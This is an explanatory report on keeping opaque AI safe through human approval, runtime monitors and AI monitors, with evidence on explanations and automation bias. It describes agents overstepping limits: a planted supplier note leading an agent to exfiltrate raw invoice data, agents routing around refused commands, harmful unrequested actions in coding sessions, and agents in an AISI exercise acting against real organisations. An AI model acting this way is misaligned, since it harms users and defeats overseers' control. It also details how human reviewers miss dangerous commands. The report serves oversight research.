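# Human command, monitoring with backup, and AI monitors: safety designs for AI that cannot be fully explained

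## What are the three designs, and what problem do they address?

An AI system is opaque when neither its users nor its makers can fully explain how it gets from input to output. Most systems that learn from examples are opaque to some degree. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs fit the training examples. They can print out every weight and still not know why a particular input produced a particular output. Hospitals, carmakers and software companies still use such systems, including where an error can injure someone or destroy property.

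Three designs are meant to make that use safe without anyone having to explain the AI first. Under human command, nothing the AI proposes takes effect until a person orders or approves it. In monitoring with backup, one party does the task while a monitor watches, and a backup corrects or takes over when the monitor detects danger. An AI monitor is a second AI system that judges what the first one does and can block it, stop it or alert a person.

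In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran 2,919 head CT scans through a commercial product that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product. Users see its verdict, bleed or no bleed, but have no access to its internals. Going by the study's counts, the verdict was wrong on 592 scans, about one in five, though that share depends heavily on which scans are tested. A radiologist cannot tell from the verdict alone whether it is wrong.

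A hospital could use this product safely in three ways, none of which makes it less opaque. It could have a radiologist read every scan and treat the product's verdict as a suggestion. It could let the software sort scans by itself while somebody watches for trouble. Or, as Fang and colleagues did at Stanford, it could train five more networks on the same task, compare their verdicts with the product's, and warn the radiologist when they disagree.

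### Assure the AI, or guard it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the possible responses into two perspectives. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek confidence in the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated examination. In the dependability perspective, they trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that they understand better. The guards check the AI's behaviour during operation and step in when a check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, mainly for arithmetical reasons.

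Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the best they can say is that it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing that a system meets the aircraft target by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

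Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their designs. If they examine a design closely and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same failure-free test supports a prediction covering a period about ten times as long. This approach does not work for opaque AI because nobody can inspect the network and conclude that it is free of faults. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has made progress, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that it is still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires.

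The argument is strongest where failures must be extremely rare. Testing becomes feasible when the target is one failure in a thousand uses, although a fair sample of real operating conditions is harder to get than it sounds. The two perspectives are also compatible. A guard on a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, which is difficult without AI, so real systems tend to fall somewhere between the two.

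Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, put the position more bluntly as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They call it an intractable problem to "align" opaque AI, that is, to make its behaviour match what people intend. In this two-page position paper, they assert the point more than they prove it. The case for guards needs only the weaker claim that nobody can currently show the AI to be safe to the level the task demands.

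### The designs side by side

The designs differ in who acts, who watches, who can overrule, and what happens after an alarm. Monitoring with backup has three rows in the table because these details depend on who backs up whom.

| Design | Who acts | Who watches | Who can overrule | What happens after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human command | The AI proposes; a person orders or approves | The same person | That person, by refusing | Nothing takes effect until the person decides |
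| Monitoring with backup: a person backs up the AI | The AI | A person, sometimes with automatic warnings | That person | The person corrects the AI or takes over |
| Monitoring with backup: a simple controller backs up the AI | The AI | A simple, verified monitor | The monitor, automatically | The controller takes over and keeps the system within safe limits |
| Monitoring with backup: an AI backs up a person | A person | An AI | The AI in some systems; in others the person keeps the last word | The AI warns the person or acts in the person's place |
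| AI monitor | An AI | A second AI | The second AI, or a person it alerts | The second AI blocks the action, stops the first AI or passes the case to a person |

The backup for an AI can be a person, such as a driver who supervises a partly automated car, or a simple controller. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a simple controller involves an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. AI flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI at the boundary. In this approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, a verified monitor and backup keep an unverified system safe while it operates.

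Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car reverses the roles, with the human driving and the machine as backup. Some of these systems use machine learning to detect obstacles. Such a monitor is a safety net if it stays silent in normal operation and intervenes only when the person seems to have missed a danger.

Fighter aircraft show the reversal most clearly. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a system on the F-16 that takes the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system contains no machine learning, and they credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. In their general diagram of runtime assurance, the monitored component, which is hard to verify, can be a neural network or a human.

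Bloomfield and Rushby want guards that engineers understand better than they understand the AI. A check on an aircraft's position easily meets that standard, but a person or a second neural network does not. The confidence engineers can have in a verified controller therefore doesn't extend to human command or AI monitors, and someone has to measure how many errors the person or the monitor catches.

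### Misses, false alarms, safe states and independence

A checker's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. The brain-scan study gives both rates if a wrong verdict from the product counts as a dangerous case and disagreement from at least one of the five extra networks counts as an alarm. All five agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 wrong verdicts, a miss rate of 23%. At least one disagreed on 848 of its 2,327 correct verdicts, a false-alarm rate of 36%.

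Few radiologists would tolerate that many interruptions, and Fang and colleagues set stricter triggers. When the product reported a bleed, they flagged the case only if two or fewer of the five networks agreed. When it reported no bleed, they flagged the case only if none agreed. By their own measure, the false alarm rate was then 1.4% or less. However, the stricter triggers no longer flag an error when only one network disagrees with the product.

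The benefit of the flags also depends on how common the danger is. For "no bleed" verdicts in a setting where 5% of scans show a bleed, the flags raised accuracy by only 0.41%, with false alarms of 1.4%. That gain is a calculation that assumes a radiologist corrects the errors the flags point to.

A safe state is a condition a system can stay in without causing harm. A failed train can stop on the track, but an aircraft in mid-air has no such state, so its backup has to keep it flying. For the scan software, the nearest equivalent is to set its verdict aside and have a radiologist read the scan in the usual way.

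Two checkers are independent if a failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. If two independent checkers each fail on one case in 10,000, both fail on only one case in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some cases are hard for every checker. The 138 scans that the product and all five networks got wrong fit that description, since most showed either an extremely faint bleed or something that closely resembled one. When two checkers fail on the same case for the same underlying reason, it is called a common-cause failure.

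### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the literature names these arrangements by the human's place in relation to a decision loop, the repeating cycle in which a system observes its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. Hobbs and Li explain how the terms are used in aerospace. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without a person's approval, which suits occasional decisions such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance, because approving every step would be too slow or unnecessary. A human out of the loop may give some initial guidance but little more.

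Human command puts a person in the loop in this sense, and a person who backs up the AI is on the loop. These terms are less useful for the other designs because they describe the human's role and don't cover what a simple controller or a second AI contributes.

On-the-loop work has an older name in engineering, supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who studied how people operate remote and automated machines, used the term for work in which a person instructs a computer from time to time, the computer handles moment-to-moment control by itself, and the person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. The person also plans the task beforehand and learns from the results, but waiting for an alarm is the part of the job that matters most for monitoring with backup.

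European guidance uses similar terms with different meanings. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published non-binding ethics guidelines for AI. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes their definition of human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". Being able to intervene is a weaker condition than a rule that nothing happens without approval.

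"Human-in-command" is the term most likely to mislead. In the guidelines, it means authority over the AI system as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects. In Principle's legal commentary, *Human oversight of AI systems*, explains that it also covers the decision whether and when to use the system. A hospital board that withdraws the scan software exercises this authority without reviewing any scans. Human command, the design in the table, is the much narrower authority to approve each action.

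Writers do not always distinguish human-in-command from human-in-the-loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, associate human-in-command with ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Their example of human-in-the-loop is a researcher who reviews an AI's choice of trial participants, and it is hard to see how the two roles differ.

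### Control and oversight

"Oversight" is an even looser word. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to define it more precisely by separating it from control. They define control as part of running the system, done before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to management and policy. It detects failures, repairs the damage, or gives people a reason to avoid future failures. They call the two together supervision. They add that oversight prevents harm only where some form of control exists to act on its findings. For example, an operator who receives a warning needs a way to stop the machine.

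By this test, human command is control, and so is monitoring with backup if the backup can act in time. An AI monitor counts as control if it blocks a dangerous command before the command runs, and as oversight if it reviews logs afterward.

Other authors define oversight differently. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) counts the ability to intervene as part of human oversight and focuses on the moment before an output takes effect. Manheim and Homewood would call intervention at that point control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues use a broader definition that includes real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient provides real-time oversight. Oversight is systemic when a designer notices over many cases that the AI's performance is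 drifting and retrains it. A hospital compliance officer who orders retraining based on patient reports provides compliance oversight.

The narrower usage is better for judging safety because anyone applying it has to ask whether someone can stop a bad output before it does harm. A rule that merely requires "human oversight" leaves that open. The distinction between control and oversight still depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector provides oversight if the line is considered a separate system, but is a human in the loop if the two are considered one system. They leave that choice to the managers, provided the managers state clearly what the supervision is for and how it achieves its purpose.

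## Why not require the AI to explain itself?

"Explanation" can mean several things, which is a problem for a rule that requires one. In experiments, the kind that engineers can produce for opaque AI has not reliably helped people reject wrong advice. If it did, a radiologist could reject the brain-scan software's verdicts when the reasons made no sense, and the hospital would have less need for extra networks or second readings.

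### Three things called explanation

A readable model, which researchers usually call interpretable, is one that a person can follow from input to output, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes one that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner again. It has three rules and uses only age and the number of past crimes, so a judge could apply it by hand.

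Engineers produce a post hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation by running a separate procedure on a model they cannot read. Many of these explanations show which parts of the input mattered. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the output. The tools SHAP and LIME, which *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists among the most common in medical AI, score individual input features such as a patient's age. Other explanations are written in sentences, or identify a change in the input that would have changed the output.

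Fully understanding a system's mechanism means knowing why it behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it will do in untested conditions. As Bloomfield and Rushby argue, nobody can yet understand a neural network this well, so a law that required such understanding would in effect ban neural networks from the task. A law that required only "an explanation" would get the after-the-fact, or post hoc, kind. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Boris Babic and colleagues observe that demanding an explanation of an opaque medical system currently means demanding post hoc methods.

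What each kind is worth depends on who receives it.

| | Engineer | Operator | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Can find a bad rule or bad data and correct it | Can see which facts the model ignores | Can recompute the output and find the faulty step |
| After-the-fact account | Gets clues about what the model wrongly relies on | Gets a reason that may not match the computation | Gets hypotheses to test by rerunning the model |
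| Full understanding of the mechanism | Could predict failures before release | Could get well-founded limits on when to use the system | Could establish why the output occurred |

In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, a literature review for the German Aerospace Center, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results and behaviour. An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging has little use for an explanation of the model's internal operations.

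Sometimes an operator needs no explanation. The *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* points out that a doctor need not understand every step of a network that outlines structures in an image, because the doctor can check the outline by eye. The guide calls for much more intelligibility in networks that make diagnoses or forecast a patient's future, whose outputs are harder to check by eye.

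### The case for readable models

People who oversee an AI have to recognise a problem before they can intervene, so Gaube and colleagues list explainability as a possible prerequisite for effective oversight. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further and wants the model itself to be understandable.

Her proposed rule, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it, would bar anyone from deploying a black box for high-stakes decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. The rule would probably keep black boxes out of most such decisions.

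Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s and free-text trouble tickets. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team could interpret the results, notice mistakes in the data and reprocess it. The most accurate models they found were simple ones.

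Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, it predicts rearrest no better than the three-rule model, although it needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for the seriousness themselves, but a judge who cannot see how the score is calculated may not know it is missing.

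*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the official air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

These examples support the rule in fewer cases than they seem to. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Part of the problem with COMPAS is secrecy, which its owner could end by publishing the model, but publishing a neural network's weights would not make the network understandable.

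The examples also come mostly from structured data, while the AI in cars, breast screening and coding tools works largely on images and text. Rudin acknowledges that deep neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and that interpretability is much harder to define in that field. She believes engineers can still build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. Where they can't, her rule permits an opaque model, which still needs safeguards.

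### Plausible and wrong

Rudin argues for readable models and against explaining black boxes after the fact. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which one.

That argument is slightly overstated. Many useful instruments are wrong a tenth of the time, and an engineer who looks at thousands of explanations can learn from the general pattern. The argument is stronger for a doctor who has to decide whether to believe one explanation about one patient.

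Even if an explanation model matched every output of the original model, it could still be wrong about how the original works, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. In American data, criminal history and age correlate with race, so an explanation model could reproduce a rearrest score quite accurately with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if the score never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

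Saliency maps can fail by leaving out too much. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not why it scored one label higher than the other. Someone who saw only the map for the correct label would probably find it convincing.

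Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known medical version of the argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They survey the available techniques and describe failures that can mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against making explainability a requirement for AI in clinical use. For a hospital, that means putting more weight on measured error rates than on a heat map beside each scan.

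According to a later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, small changes to the input can change an explanation, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may then raise a clinician's trust without making errors easier to spot. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say the user is left with "ersatz understanding".

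After-the-fact explanations also have defenders. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* lists the benefits that supporters claim, including better understanding, more appropriate reliance and less risk to patients. It also sets out the critics' view that an explanation matches the model's actual reasoning only by chance. That view is too strong as a general rule, because one method that Theis and colleagues describe traces a prediction backward through the network itself and can reveal correct predictions made for the wrong reasons. An approximate explanation can be informative without being a safe basis for deciding a single case. Experiments can test whether it helps the person who has to decide.

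### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Early experiments looked encouraging because people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in that evidence. In one of the earlier studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People would have done better by accepting every recommendation. When an AI is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them more likely to accept its recommendations will appear to help.

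Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. Some explanations came from the AI and some from human experts.

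The human-AI teams did better than either the human or the AI alone on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Explaining the alternative answer when the AI was unsure, to encourage doubt, did not significantly improve the final result either.

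Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose an AI is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and explanations make people five percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong. People get 40 more cases right by accepting good advice and 10 more wrong by accepting bad advice. Overall accuracy rises by three points, but if the bad advice concerns missed tumours, the miss rate rises too.

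*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a larger body of evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Values around 0.2 count as small and around 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

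In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, an arrangement close to human command. Explanations made little difference. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, combinations scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, a gap that was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

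Whether the human or the AI was better at the task mattered far more. When the human was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, adding the human made results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment that fits this idea, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The researchers who ran that experiment also tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, where people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

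The pooled experiments varied widely, and most measured overall performance, so the averages do not give a miss rate for any particular hospital or vehicle. The experiments also predate most work on generative AI, which can explain itself in fluent prose.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's solo performance, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

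This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002). The finding is more favourable to explanations than the 2024 result, but it provides little evidence about whether they help people reject wrong advice. If the AI is stronger than the people using it, as it was on decision tasks in this analysis, they would also do better just by following its advice more often. The researchers treat the comparison as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, and because they did not correct for making multiple comparisons.

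*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several types of input, reports results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Natural-language explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That small drop could easily be chance, and the data would also fit a modest improvement. With or without explanations, people left about six in ten wrong recommendations uncorrected. The paper cautions against reading the gain on correct advice as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

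Flaws in an AI's explanation may help people spot an error in its answer. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), some participants treated logical fallacies in the AI's explanations as a sign that its verdict might be unsound. Readers can't catch a wrong verdict this way when the argument for it has no visible flaws. In the same study, people who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more, though the link was weak.

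### What explanation can still do

In human command, a hospital should measure how often its own radiologists reject wrong verdicts with and without an on-screen explanation, rather than assume that the explanation lowers the miss rate. Explanations are most likely to help when they point to something the person can check independently, such as a spot on the scan or a quoted source. Otherwise, a convincing explanation may make the person more likely to agree with the AI because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement.

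Explanations are more useful before the system goes into service. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organisations often use them only internally, for troubleshooting. Engineers can use explanations that are sometimes wrong because they can test what each one suggests. For example, if saliency maps suggest that a car's pedestrian detector relies on the pavement behind the pedestrian, an engineer can collect images of people on grass and gravel and count how many the detector misses. That count is evidence of how well the detector works on those surfaces, even if the maps turn out to be misleading.

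The same count can help set a monitor's limits. If the detector does badly away from pavements, the monitor can slow the car or hand over control there. Many monitors, like the position check on the unmanned aircraft, don't need the count. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) point out in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers can base such a monitor on a model of the controlled system, such as a chemical plant, without knowing how the AI works.

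When the guard itself relies on AI for perception, however, Bloomfield and Rushby include explanations among several ways to reduce the trust that engineers must place in it, along with diverse components and narrowly defined operating conditions. AI monitors can also read the reasoning that a language model writes out as it works, which is a different kind of evidence.

After an accident, investigators need records before explanations. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat logging as a potentially critical function, and cite the difficulty of proving faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system. If the AI is opaque, the log must record its exact inputs and outputs, and someone must keep the version of the model that was running. Investigators can then give that model the same inputs, change one at a time and see when the output changes. An explanation produced after the accident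 can suggest which input to change first.

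## Does a person who must approve each action catch the AI's mistakes?

A person who must approve each action does not reliably catch the AI's mistakes. In the largest experiment on approving an AI coding agent's commands, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In an experiment on breast scans, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. People scored better in two smaller experiments where more than a third of the requests were bad, and better still when the screen showed evidence that did not come from the AI.

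### One approval, step by step

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Under human command, it pauses before running a risky command and shows a prompt for the programmer to approve or refuse.

Approval prompts usually contain little information. Most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and a few products just ask whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. A programmer who reads only the prompt cannot tell what that code does.

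Sometimes no single step looks dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note containing planted instructions then leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To refuse correctly, the user has to remember the original restriction and know how the agent built the file.

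People decide quickly. When Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers a bare approval prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds. Some programmers face hundreds of prompts in a session, and at that speed 200 prompts take 54 minutes.

A programmer with more time could open the file, read the log or run a test, but much of the most readily available evidence comes from the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that took an action may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify it. People's own checks can miss the problem too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents, testing the agents' work and looking over the results, but none of their checks produced the evidence needed to reveal a silent defect, a fault with no visible symptom. The participants were about equally confident on every task, although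 they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others.

Approving an action causes no immediate trouble, but refusing it stops the work, and someone has to find another way to do it. The agent may look for one itself, since agents are built to try alternative paths after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. One refusal can therefore lead straight to another request for approval.

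### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions, all of which a person must meet to be an effective overseer who reduces the risk from an AI system.

The first condition is causal power, the ability to change the outcome. A working stop button on a factory robot provides it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it. The person doesn't need to know everything about the system. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so dull that they can't keep their mind from wandering, and they then lack self-control. The last is fitting intentions, which means the person has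 to want to reduce the risk.

Human command supplies most of the causal power, since nothing takes effect without approval, but it doesn't guarantee epistemic access, self-control or the right intentions. A one-line prompt gives the programmer poor epistemic access, and answering many of them in a row wears down self-control. The programmer's intentions are also mixed, because they are supposed to check the agent but also want the job finished. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict and give the example of a personnel manager who has to correct a hiring system's unfair rankings while also inviting only the best candidates.

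People who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may accept an output they doubt.

The four conditions work well as a checklist for finding weak points in an approval process, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or attention is enough for a given task. Gaube and colleagues add that catching errors also depends on how easy the errors are to detect. For example, a radiologist who meets all four conditions will still miss a bleed that is too faint to see.

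### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. Both mistakes become more likely as the machine gets better. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, people may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

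Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes a minute. The programmer then spends about 17 hours on checks for each dangerous command. If the agent improves until only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, that rises to 167 hours, and few people would keep checking carefully for that long.

A better AI can be safer overall even if its supervisor is less attentive. If an agent makes ten dangerous proposals per 1,000 and the person stops half, five get through. If it makes one per 1,000 and the person stops only 14%, an average of 0.86 get through. But the safety then comes mostly from the AI making fewer dangerous proposals, and an organisation would be wrong to count on the person to catch those that remain.

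The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue more than trust in the agent. Some developers watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary, and they review approval requests less closely, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

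### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured automation bias in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale, while the screen showed a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

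Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced readers 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even then very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

These figures are not miss rates for a real hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated. A system that gave wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor product. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also acknowledged not comparing these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard to rate.

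A University of Nottingham team published a newer experiment in July 2026 that includes that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked a little less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

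The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and only 21% without it. A mark gives the reader something to examine and reject, whereas the tool leaves a missed cancer unmarked, just as it would a healthy scan. This small pilot study doesn't settle the matter. False alarms did sway inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 after it raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

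A hospital therefore can't estimate the miss rate of human command from how well its radiologists read without the AI. In the Nottingham experiment, the same people found far fewer of the same cancers when they had a tool that missed those cancers than when they read without it.

### The 1,053-tester study

The largest test of human approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the post, Anthropic announces that its coding agent, Claude Code, will by default replace most permission prompts with an AI classifier that checks each action before it runs.

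Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

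The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and missed the rest. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have caught only six more.

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a 50th prompt, that difference between the groups would explain part of the drop.

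Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use. Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so we can't tell from the 3% how many dangerous ones users approve. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it isn't evidence that they catch more dangers in them, since they may reject a plan for being slow or clumsy. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts.

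The study's 13.6% may not hold in other settings. The vendor ran the sessions for Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to replace the prompts and published the results itself. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. The study covered only coding tasks, with one dangerous command per person. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test, which matters because a checker that refused every command would have scored 100%.

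Some evidence from real projects supports this. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

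People did better in two smaller experiments. With a bare prompt, the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Going by the reported counts and differences, people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. An automated reviewer blocked about six percentage points fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

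Both experiments used short sessions in which bad requests were common, at half the total in one and 39% in the other. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to daily work. The tasks and prompts also differed, so rarity is only one possible reason for the gap. Still, even people with good reason to be suspicious approved about half the unsafe requests when they had only a bare prompt.

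### A maintainer who refused

Human approval stopped an attack in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. The institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

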